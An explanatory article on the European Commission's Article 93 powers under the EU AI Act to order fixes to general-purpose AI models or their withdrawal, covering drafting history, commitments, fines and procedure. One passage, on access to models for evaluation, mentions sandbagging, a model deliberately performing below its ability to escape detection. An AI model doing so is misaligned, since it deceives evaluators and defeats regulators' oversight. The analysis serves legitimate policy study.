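# Article 93 of the EU AI Act: the Commission's power to order fixes to general-purpose AI models or their removal from the market

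## How the Commission came to supervise general-purpose AI models, 2021 to 2024

Article 93 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, gives the European Commission, the EU's executive body, a power over companies that develop general-purpose AI models. The Commission may request that a company comply with its legal duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. It may also make commitments offered by the company binding. The Act sets out this power in Section 5 of Chapter IX, after the Commission's powers to monitor companies, request information and test models. A company that ignores a measure risks a fine under Article 101.

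### General-purpose models and the duties of their providers

The Act treats AI models and AI systems separately. A system is the finished product, such as a chatbot or a tool for sorting job applications, and a model is the trained component inside it. Under the legal definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 89 Monitoring actions*, a general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other developers can build it into many different systems. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service, gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The provider is the company or person that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name.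 A provider in California that sells in the EU has the same duties as one in Paris.

Some of these models also pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Under the definition in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, the risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies and users that depend on the model.

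Such capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that maintains a guide to the Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. The provider may argue that the model still poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

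Article 53 requires all providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on their models, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models need only adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary, unless the model poses systemic risk. Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before they place a model on the market there, with an exception for open-source releases. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the models, assess and mitigate their risks, record and report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity.

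A provider can show that it meets these duties by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and describes Meta as the most prominent company to stay out. Signing does not create a legal presumption that the provider complies, but it has practical value. The Commission has announced in guidelines that it will concentrate on whether signatories keep to the Code, while other providers can expect more requests for information.

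### From a law about uses to a law about models

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 contained none of these duties. It sorted AI by use, banning some uses and regulating others as high-risk, and it placed the burden on whoever supplied the finished system. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis from the weeks after the final political deal, the proposal mentioned suppliers of pre-trained models only as third parties who should cooperate, "as appropriate", with system providers. The Commission had in mind narrow models for tasks like classifying images. The proposal also came before the public launch of the first generative AI tools, according to Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act*.

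The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, moved slowly towards rules for general-purpose AI. The Slovenian presidency explicitly excluded it, and the French presidency then added a title on general-purpose systems. The Council adopted its position under the Czech presidency on 6 December 2022, days after the launch of ChatGPT. The position extended certain high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI but left the details to a later act of the Commission. A model provider could still avoid regulation by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of use.

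The European Parliament was working more slowly and had time to react to ChatGPT. Its position of 14 June 2023 placed duties directly on providers of "foundation models", the term then common for what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models. Providers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, involve independent experts, and document any risks they could not remove. These duties applied before anyone had built the model into a product, which raised an enforcement problem because the proposal relied on national authorities to check products.

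The Commission's supervisory role took shape in autumn 2023 in the trilogues, the closed negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission. On 17 October, the Spanish presidency of the Council sent member states a note with possible compromises, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The presidency argued that the models' complexity made it important to centralise expertise, and outlined an "AI Office" inside the Commission that would request documents, organise compliance checks and investigate alerts. The office could also take corrective action, "including suspension of the model as a last resort". The note included no draft legal text for the office or its powers.

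On 7 November the presidency went further. Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) summarises its proposal, under which the Commission alone would investigate and enforce certain duties on foundation models. It could demand access to a model, impose sanctions or order a provider to comply. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for foundation models. They preferred a code of conduct, with sanctions possible only after repeated breaches, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*. They accepted that a European body should be responsible for AI governance.

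By 28 November the presidency had draft articles. A further note under the same title, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), contains an "Article F", headed "Power to request measures", that is recognisably the present Article 93. Articles A to E became Articles 88 to 92, and Article G, on fines, became Article 101. The draft already included structured dialogue, meaning talks with the provider before a measure, and binding commitments.

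Article F listed restriction, withdrawal and recall in its clause on risk mitigation, as examples of what the authority could require once an evaluation had raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. The authority therefore needed an evaluation before it could order a model off the market. Article 68k, the version that the member states' ambassadors endorsed on 2 February 2024, put these three measures in a separate clause that does not mention an evaluation. The final Act keeps that arrangement. Neither draft explains the change, so it is unclear whether the negotiators meant to widen the power or only to tidy the list.

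The November draft differed from the final Act in other details. It repeatedly left the choice between "Commission" and "AI Office" open in square brackets. It provided for remote access to models but did not mention source code, which the final Article 92 includes. It also gave providers who followed an approved code of practice a presumption of conformity that the final Act does not contain, and set the compute threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the final figure.

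The fifth and last trilogue ran from 6 to 8 December 2023 and settled the political questions. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, a presidency note of 26 January 2024 on the outcome, presents the compute threshold of 10^25 as a compromise, higher than Parliament had first wanted and lower than the Council's mandate. The Commission must adjust the threshold as technology develops. There is good reason for that duty. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* warned that smaller models with better training data could already outperform larger ones, and that any compute threshold would lose its meaning over time.

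The negotiators centralised enforcement for general-purpose AI models and kept national supervision for AI systems. According to European Sources Online, Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024, the Council approved it on 21 May, and it was published in the Official Journal on 12 July. It entered into force on 1 August.

### The powers in Section 5, in order

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the duties on general-purpose models, and says it must entrust this work to the AI Office (activeMind.legal, *Article 88*). The office is part of the Commission, not an independent agency. The definition that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Article 89* describes it as a "function" of the Commission and provides that every reference to the office counts as a reference to the Commission.

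Article 89 lets the AI Office take the steps it needs to monitor whether providers comply with the Act, including whether they keep to approved codes of practice. It also gives downstream providers, the companies that build a model into their own AI systems, the right to complain. On 31 July 2026 the Commission published a complaint form, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, which covers alleged infringements of Articles 53 to 55. The Future of Life Institute considers these companies unusually well placed to notice a breach, since they hold part of the provider's documentation and know the model better than an ordinary user. But they may depend commercially on the provider they would be reporting.

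Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts selected by the Commission can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. A simple majority of the panel must support the alert. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93.

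Article 91 allows the Commission to demand the documentation that providers must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for their answers.

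Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself, either to assess compliance when the answers under Article 91 are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the panel. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission may appoint outside experts and may request access to the model through an application programming interface (the channel through which software sends queries to a model) or other technical means, including source code.

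Article 93, on measures, comes next, and Article 94 ends the section with the provider's procedural rights. Cases will probably follow the order of Articles 91 to 93, which Christoph describes as powers that escalate in sequence, but the law makes only some of the steps compulsory. The Commission can evaluate a model to check compliance only after an information request has fallen short, and it can impose a measure to mitigate systemic risk only after an evaluation. It can evaluate a model for systemic risk without first requesting information, and it can request that a provider comply with Article 53 without first carrying out an evaluation. Structured dialogue before an information request, a demand for access or a measure is always optional.

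### National authorities and AI systems

Member states enforce the Act for most AI systems. Each must designate a notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that assess high-risk systems before sale, and a market surveillance authority, which checks systems already on the market. Market surveillance authorities can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. Marcelin notes that member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities and contact points, but that in March 2026 the Commission's list included contact points for only eight of the 27 states.

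This unevenness helps explain why the legislators wanted a single supervisor for models. DATUREX's *Recital 162* reproduces the official reason, which is to make the best use of expertise at EU level. Christoph draws a comparison with the EU's data protection law, which national authorities have enforced inconsistently and with too few resources. Centralisation does not solve the resource problem, though. Christoph also cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which judged the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

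The Commission also has fewer investigative powers over model providers than national authorities have over suppliers of AI systems. Orrick (2024) observes that market surveillance authorities can inspect sites, whereas the Act does not directly empower the Commission to inspect a model provider's premises, interview its staff or take statements. The Commission depends instead on documents, written answers and access to the model. It does have powers to inspect, interview and take statements under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

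A market surveillance authority may ask the Commission to use its powers over a model when the authority needs this to carry out its own tasks. If the authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, the AI Office must supply that information. Under the original Act, the AI Office also supervises AI systems made by the same company as the underlying model. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the AI Office's supervision, including to AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines. The resulting amendment, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office among the amendment's main changes, but Article 93 still covers only models.

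### When the rules apply

The duties in Articles 53 to 55 took effect a year before the powers to enforce them. The original Article 113, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, applies the Act in general from 2 August 2026 but sets earlier dates for certain chapters. Chapter V, which contains these duties, applied from 2 August 2025. Chapter IX has no earlier date, so the powers in its Section 5 (Articles 88 to 94) began on 2 August 2026. The legislators also delayed Article 101 until then, so providers faced no fines during the first year. The Digital Omnibus postponed many rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 or later but did not change this date.

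During the intervening year, the AI Office received information from providers and held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with them. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission calls these dialogues its "first tool of choice" and says it will continue them after August 2026, using its formal powers when dialogue is not enough.

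Providers of general-purpose AI models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance, even if they modify the models in the meantime.

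## What Article 93 lets the Commission require

A measure under Article 93(1) must be "necessary and appropriate". Point (a) covers compliance, point (b) covers mitigation, and point (c) covers restriction, withdrawal or recall. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks no changes to the article since 2024.

### Compliance and mitigation

Point (a) covers the duties in Articles 53 and 54, so the Commission can use it to obtain missing technical documentation, for example. It does not mention Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk, and point (b) fills only part of that gap. Suppose a provider tests its model properly but fails to report a serious incident. That breaches Article 55, so point (a) does not apply, and the missing report cannot replace the evaluation that point (b) requires. The Commission could still fine the provider,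 because Article 101 covers infringements of any "relevant provisions" of the Act. The Future of Life Institute thinks it highly plausible that this phrase extends to procedural duties such as those in Article 52, which requires providers to notify the Commission of models above the compute threshold. Point (a) omits Article 52 too, so it gives the Commission no clear power to order providers to correct breaches of Article 52 or 55.

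Under point (b), the Commission can require mitigation only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. An incident report or an alert from the scientific panel may justify an evaluation but cannot replace it. The Commission does not have to show that the provider broke any rule or that harm is certain, so a provider that meets all its duties may still have to add safeguards if the Commission's tests reveal a danger. The Act does not list mitigation measures, but they could presumably include stronger filters or tighter security around the model.

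### Taking a model off the market

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found only seven with a binding requirement to stop a system or service. Of these requirements, only Article 93(1)(c) applied to a general-purpose model itself.

Point (c), which covers restriction, withdrawal and recall, is also the least specific part of the article. Point (b) requires an evaluation, but point (c) has no condition beyond "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, it lets the Commission request withdrawal without an evaluation or any earlier request. The drafting history is consistent with this reading, since the negotiators took restriction, withdrawal and recall out of the mitigation clause between November 2023 and February 2024. There is also a practical argument for it, because if withdrawal depended on an evaluation, a provider could delay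 it by refusing access to the model.

Alternatively, point (c) can be read as a last resort for the problems described in points (a) and (b). Christoph reads the article roughly this way, with the AI Office acting on non-compliance or serious systemic risk and restricting or removing a model "in the most extreme case". This reading avoids an odd result of the literal one, under which the Commission needs an evaluation to demand a new safeguard but not to remove the whole model.

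The literal reading fits the wording better, but proportionality reduces the difference in practice. Under this general principle of EU law, a measure must be suitable for its aim, go no further than necessary and not impose a burden out of proportion to its benefit. Withdrawing a model because its training summary was late would almost certainly fail that test. In most cases the Commission would have to explain why compliance or mitigation was not enough. But the principle does not prescribe a sequence of steps. If a model posed a grave and immediate danger, withdrawal could be the mildest measure that worked, and the Commission could order it first.

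Article 93 does not oblige the Commission to act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) contrasts this discretion with the rules on high-risk AI systems, under which authorities must respond to serious incidents. Perez draws a similar contrast with the rules for systems that break the law, which a national authority must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall within 15 working days at most. If the operator does not, the authority must restrict or remove the system itself. In some circumstances, authorities can also ask online intermediaries to cut off access to a system, according to *Regulating AI Agents*. Article 93 has no deadline and applies only to providers. If a provider refuses, the article does not let the Commission remove the model itself.

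### Whether a request binds the provider

The word "request" suggests that a provider may say no. By contrast, Article 93(3) lets the Commission make commitments binding "by decision", and a decision in EU law binds the company it is addressed to. The Future of Life Institute also points out that Article 93 contains no express duty to carry out a measure, whereas Articles 91 and 92 expressly oblige providers to supply information and access.

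A request under Article 93 is best understood as an order, largely because of the penalty rules. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93. The Future of Life Institute also connects the request to the provider's general duty to cooperate under Article 53(3). The Act also uses the word "request" for access to a model under Article 92, and the Procedural Regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), has the Commission make that request in a decision. The Regulation has no matching rule for Article 93, but the same form would make sense there.

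The EU courts could review that order, though by a different route from a fine. Article 101 gives the Court of Justice unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. To challenge the order itself, a provider would have to bring an action for annulment under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which is available against Commission acts that produce legal effects, whatever they are called. The court can annul the order but cannot replace it with its own, and the order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. The provider normally has two months to sue. A provider that treats the order as an informal request and waits for a fine before objecting may be too late to challenge the order.

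### The provider's procedural rights

Article 94 gives model providers protections taken from product safety law. It applies Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation to them "mutatis mutandis" (with the necessary changes) and preserves any more specific rights in the AI Act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows.

Under Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), an authority must state the exact grounds for a measure, communicate the measure to the company without delay, and tell the company what remedies are available and when they expire. The article refers to remedies under national law, but because the Commission is an EU institution, this presumably becomes a reference to the EU courts.

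The company also has a right to be heard before the authority acts, with at least 10 working days to respond. The authority may skip this step if the need to protect health, safety or another public interest covered by the relevant law is too urgent. If it does, it must hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* describes a hearing before any measure "except in an emergency". The exception could be wide in practice, because the AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety.

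Ten working days is short for a dispute over the behaviour of a complex model, and the provider may not have seen all the evidence. The Procedural Regulation grants access to the Commission's file only after preliminary findings in a case that may lead to a fine. A provider facing only a measure would have to rely on the more general right of access to one's file in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

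### Withdrawal and recall in practice

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, withdrawal means any measure "aiming to prevent" a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means any measure aiming to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. Point (c) also refers to restricting a model's "making available on the market", and the Act's definition of that phrase expressly covers models. It means supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even for free.

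The obvious solution is to apply the definitions of withdrawal and recall to models by analogy, because otherwise two of the three measures in point (c) would have no defined meaning. Perez concludes that the Commission's power covers only a model's availability on the market, not systems in operation. But for high-risk AI systems, Perez reads the authorities' powers as extending to systems already running, because the definition of recall refers to disabling use. If the same definition applies to models, a recall could also require a provider to switch off a model for existing customers.

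Suppose an evaluation shows that a model can help people attack hospital computer networks, and that its safeguards do not prevent this. The provider runs the model on its own servers, and customers reach it through an app or an application programming interface. A restriction could limit access to vetted security companies. A withdrawal could stop the provider from accepting new customers in the EU, and a recall could cut off existing ones, including companies that have built the model into their own products. An earlier draft of the Act, reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, defined recall only as the return of a system to its provider, which would have made little sense here because customers have no copy to return. The final definition also covers disabling a system's use, which fits this case much better.

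Even in this easier case, the provider must work out which customers to cut off. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. Perez recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Blocking access by country is simpler, but a developer based elsewhere may sell a product in the EU that is built on the model. The Future of Life Institute thinks the Act could also apply to the model's provider in that case, although this is untested. A shutdown also doesn't undo earlier effects, such as messages the model may have sent or records it may have changed while operating as an agent.

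Suppose the provider has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and thousands of people have downloaded them. The provider can delete the files from its own website and ask other sites to do the same, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it cannot roll back all existing copies or guarantee that users will adopt an update. Releasing a corrected version as mitigation under point (b) would therefore do little about copies of the old one. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that anyone with the weights can also retrain a model to bypass its safety features.

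Article 93 does not help the Commission pursue those copies, because it applies only to the provider. None of the forty instruments Perez examined is addressed to the hubs from which people download models. The definition of recall may also allow the provider to comply while the model continues to circulate, since it covers measures "aiming to achieve" a result. A provider that removed the files, warned known users and asked other hosts to delete their copies could argue that it did what the Commission requested. It would also have a defence against a fine, because fines require intent or negligence.

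This is a serious weakness, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. The most effective time to act is before release, but Article 93 is of little use then because the Act's definition excludes models still in development. The Code of Practice partly covers this stage. Its signatories promise not to release a model if they find its systemic risks unacceptable, but they make that judgement themselves.

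### Structured dialogue and binding commitments

Before the Commission requests a measure, the AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the provider of any general-purpose model. Article 93(2) does not set the dialogue's agenda, duration or form, and providers have no right under the article to insist on one.

The Commission can make commitments binding in fewer cases. Under Article 93(3), the provider must have a model with systemic risk and must offer, during a structured dialogue, to take steps to mitigate a systemic risk at EU level. If a small provider with an inadequate copyright policy promises to improve it, the Commission cannot use Article 93(3) to make that promise binding. The Commission can also refuse an offer that meets the conditions.

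If the Commission accepts the commitments, it makes them binding and declares "no further grounds for action". It gives up the chance to impose its own measure for the same risk, at least while the facts remain the same and the provider keeps its commitments, and it closes the case without establishing whether the provider broke the law. In return, it gets an enforceable promise, probably sooner than it could win a contested case. Under the Procedural Regulation, the Commission can reopen proceedings if the provider breaks its commitments, if the provider's information was incomplete or misleading, or if the systemic risk changes significantly.

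Christoph notes that this bargain is modelled on EU competition law. Under Article 9 of Regulation 1/2003, a company can offer commitments that address concerns in the Commission's preliminary assessment. According to an OECD paper, the Commission presents its preliminary concerns and a timeframe, and the company may leave the talks at any moment. The Commission can then normally continue towards a decision prohibiting the conduct. Article 93(3) does not require a preliminary assessment, so a model provider may have to make an offer with less information about the case against it.

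In competition law, a commitment decision does not certify that the company's conduct was lawful, according to a ruling of the EU Court of Justice reported in Mondaq's *Non-binding nature of commitment decisions adopted by the Commission on national courts*. By the same logic, a decision under Article 93(3) that ends a case would not certify that a model was safe or that its provider had complied with the Act. Breaking commitments can be expensive. *The Increasing (Ab)use of Commitments in European Antitrust Law* (Grassani, 2013) reports that in March 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft the equivalent of $794 million for failing to keep promises from 2009 about its Internet Explorer browser.

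Article 71 of the Digital Services Act is closer in wording. As reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, it lets very large platforms and search engines offer commitments during proceedings, and uses the same phrase, "no further grounds for action". But those commitments must ensure compliance with the Digital Services Act, whereas commitments under Article 93(3) must address a systemic risk. An AI provider can therefore offer them even if it is not suspected of breaking a rule, and before the Commission has opened formal proceedings.

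The Commission first used Article 71 against TikTok. In April 2024 the company launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, with a programme that rewarded users for tasks such as watching videos and inviting friends. The Commission was concerned that the rewards could be addictive, especially for children, and that TikTok had not submitted the required risk assessment before the launch. On 22 April it opened proceedings and warned that it intended to suspend the programme. Two days later it took note of TikTok's decision to suspend the rewards voluntarily.

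TikTok then offered to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get round the withdrawal. The Commission made both commitments binding on 5 August and closed the case, 105 days after opening it. According to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024), breaking either commitment would immediately breach the Digital Services Act and could lead to a fine. A separate investigation of TikTok, opened in February, continued.

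The threat of suspension probably helped, and point (c) of Article 93(1) could give the AI Office similar leverage in a structured dialogue. But the TikTok case was unusually simple, because the company gave up one new feature in two countries and anyone could check whether it had gone. An AI provider is more likely to promise better safeguards in a model that it keeps selling and updating, and the Commission would have to test whether they work. A later case against the online marketplace AliExpress is a better guide to that task. The European Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress commitments under Digital Services Act binding* describes promises ranging from detecting harmful products to giving researchers access to data, with regular reports from a monitoring trustee. Article 93(3) does not provide for a trustee, so the Commission would have to obtain one as part of the provider's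 offer.

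## Fines, procedure and urgent orders: the rules completed in July 2026

If a provider refuses to carry out a measure, the Commission cannot itself remove the model from the market, so it relies on the threat of a fine. Article 101 of the Act sets the grounds for a fine and the maximum amount. The Procedural Regulation of July 2026 adds the steps that lead to a fine. It also lets the Commission issue urgent orders, a power the Act does not mention.

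### Grounds for a fine

Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider that infringed the relevant provisions of the Act, failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93, or withheld access to a model for an evaluation. It may also fine a provider that failed to comply with an information request or gave an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to one.

The Commission's power to fine a provider for refusing a measure matters most when the provider has broken no other rule, as can happen when an evaluation reveals a systemic risk. In that case, the Commission can fine the provider only if it requests a measure and the provider fails to comply. Article 101 does not settle whether a provider that breaches Article 53, and then refuses a measure to correct the breach, can be fined up to the maximum once or twice.

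To fine a provider on any ground, the Commission must find that it acted intentionally or negligently. In competition and data protection cases, the EU courts treat a company as at least negligent if it could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the rules. A provider that has received a reasoned request for a measure can hardly claim it was unaware. A provider that tried to comply and failed has a better defence. For example, if the Commission told a provider to stop its model from helping with cyberattacks, and the provider retrained the model but users found a way round the new safeguards, the Commission would have to show that the provider had been careless.

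### How large a fine can be

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher of the two when turnover exceeds EUR 500 million.

| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUR 200 million | EUR 6 million | EUR 15 million | 7.5% |
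| EUR 500 million | EUR 15 million | EUR 15 million | 3% |
| EUR 20 billion | EUR 600 million | EUR 600 million | 3% |

The maximum fine is therefore a larger share of turnover for small providers, and a start-up with no revenue could in theory owe EUR 15 million. Article 99, which covers fines related to AI systems, caps fines for small and medium-sized companies at the lower of its two amounts. Article 101 has no such rule, although any fine must still be proportionate. Christoph calculates that 3% of Alphabet's turnover would exceed EUR 9 billion. The maximum percentages are higher under the Digital Services Act (6%) and the EU's data protection law (4%).

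Christoph also gives a lower ceiling, 1% of turnover or EUR 7.5 million, for providers that ignore information requests or deny access to a model. The official text of Article 101 does not include it. The figures probably come from Article 99, which sets them for giving misleading information to national authorities. For the provider with EUR 20 billion in turnover, the difference in the maximum fine is EUR 400 million. A lower ceiling could also weaken Article 93, because the Commission needs an evaluation before it can require mitigation, and a provider could face a smaller fine for blocking the evaluation than for refusing the measure.

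When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, as well as any binding commitments under Article 93(3) and any commitments in a code of practice. Article 101 does not specify whether commitments raise or lower the fine. Keeping a commitment should help the provider, while breaking one could suggest that it knew about the risk and did too little. Appealing carries some risk because the Court of Justice can increase the fine.

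A single fine may not persuade a provider to act if selling the model earns more than the fine. EU law often deals with this through periodic penalty payments, which build up for each day that a company fails to comply. Article 101 mentions these payments where it covers how the amount is set, and the Procedural Regulation mentions them in its rules on time limits. But as Uuk (2026) pointed out for the Future of Life Institute in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, neither text sets out the grounds, procedure or maximum for them. The Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms, set out all three.

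Uuk asked the Commission to fill this gap in the Procedural Regulation, but the final text does not fill it. The Commission may have had little choice, because a penalty needs a clear basis in legislation and Article 101 gives it express power only to impose fines. The Commission could presumably repeat its request and fine a second refusal, but it would need new findings and a new hearing each time.

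### From draft to regulation

The Act left the detailed procedure to the Commission. Bertuzzi's *Enforcement of AI models' rules in preparation by EU Commission* (2025) reported that officials were preparing a single act on investigations, evaluations, confidentiality and sanctions. The public consultation on the draft ran from 12 March to 9 April 2026, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The Commission adopted the final text on 20 July. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives its entry into force as 10 August, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began. The Digital Omnibus, published in the Official Journal as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on 24 July, left Article 93 unchanged.

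Much of the consultation concerned access to models. Article 92 mentions interfaces and source code, and the European Commission's Procedural Regulation adds model weights, hosting infrastructure and any level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logs that would record the Commission's tests.

BSA (2026), a software industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected that evaluators with access to a model's weights could retrain it and use it for other purposes, and argued that controlled access through an interface was enough. Uuk disagreed, citing the evaluation organisation METR, which had tested OpenAI's o3 model with limited access and warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging", where a model deliberately performs below its ability. If a dangerous model could do this undetected, the Commission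 might never find the "serious and substantiated concern" that it needs before it can require mitigation.

The Commission kept the broad list and made smaller concessions. Access must now be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. The draft let the Commission order providers to "disable and remove" logging, but the final text lets it order only disabling. Outside experts must declare their interests, which Uuk had requested, and providers may raise concerns about an expert's independence, which industry had wanted.

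### Proceedings that may end in a fine

The Commission can ask a provider for information, evaluate its model and request a measure without opening proceedings, then open them only if the provider refuses. It can also open proceedings straight away if it suspects a breach of the Act.

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It can set a longer deadline or extend one on a reasoned request. The draft had set the minimum at 14 days, and CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry association, had asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases. The final rules keep the draft's 50-page limit on the reply, not counting annexes of evidence, although CCIA Europe wanted exceptions for complex technical cases.

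BSA also criticised the lack of an oral hearing and of an independent hearing officer, both of which exist in EU competition cases. It argued that written submissions alone might not be enough to resolve a dispute about a model's architecture, training and risks. The Commission added neither, which puts providers at a disadvantage because the Commission investigates the case, makes the preliminary findings and decides on the fine. The Court of Justice can review the decision in full, but only after the Commission has made it.

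Once the provider has the preliminary findings, it can ask to see the file. It receives the documents that the findings mention, with other people's business secrets removed. It can also name outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may read almost all of the file unredacted under the Commission's conditions but may not pass the contents on to the provider. CCIA Europe considered even this access too broad, because the file could contain source code or trade secrets. The file does not include the internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board or the scientific panel, so a provider may never see the panel's internal discussion of the alert that started its case.

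The Commission must close the proceedings if it finds no grounds for a fine. If a downstream provider's complaint led to the case, the Commission must first hear the complainant's views. It can later reopen the case if commitments are broken or a measure proves ineffective. The rule on ineffective measures cites Article 93(3), which covers commitments. This looks like a drafting mistake, since measures come under Article 93(1).

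According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026), the draft allowed the Commission to reopen a case "at any time". CCIA Europe wanted to limit reopening to cases with significant new evidence. The final text omits "at any time", but the reasons it lists for reopening are still only examples, so the change may have little effect.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if it was continuing or repeated, from when it ended. Any step in the investigation restarts the period, including an information request or an invitation to a structured dialogue, so a provider cannot make the period expire by prolonging talks. The outer limit is ten years, plus any time during which the Commission's decision is before the Court of Justice. If a provider gave a misleading answer in March 2027, the Commission would normally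 have until March 2032 to fine it. If the Commission requested more documents in March 2030, the deadline would move to March 2035, and later steps could extend it to March 2037 at most, not counting time in court. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it, and steps to enforce payment restart that period too.

### Broken commitments

Article 101 does not list breach of a binding commitment as a ground for a fine. It covers failure to comply with "a measure requested under Article 93", but a provider offers a commitment and the Commission accepts it rather than requesting it. The Procedural Regulation's rule on reopening cases also mentions measures and commitments separately.

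Other EU laws are clearer about fines for breaking commitments. The fine on Microsoft for breaking its browser commitments rested on an express rule in competition law. The unofficial commentary *Article 71* explains that under the Digital Services Act, breaking a binding commitment is a violation in itself, with a maximum fine of 6% of turnover. The AI Act takes its wording on commitments from the Digital Services Act but leaves out the penalty for breaking them.

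The Commission could argue that a commitment becomes a measure once a decision makes it binding. Otherwise a provider could offer safeguards, have its case closed and then drop them without an automatic penalty. The Commission could also argue that breaking a binding decision under Article 93 infringes a "relevant provision" of the Act. Both arguments are possible, but courts tend to read penalty rules narrowly, and the legislators had clearer precedents to copy.

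The Commission's safest option is to fine the provider for the underlying conduct, rather than for breaking the promise itself. If a provider promised to filter dangerous requests and then removed the filter, the Commission could open or reopen a case and argue that the provider had breached its Article 55 duty to mitigate systemic risks. It could also request the filter as a measure and fine a refusal. But requesting a measure would require an evaluation, which the Commission may not have carried out if the provider offered commitments early. The Commission could complete its evaluation before accepting commitments, so that it has less work to do if the provider breaks them.

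### Interim measures

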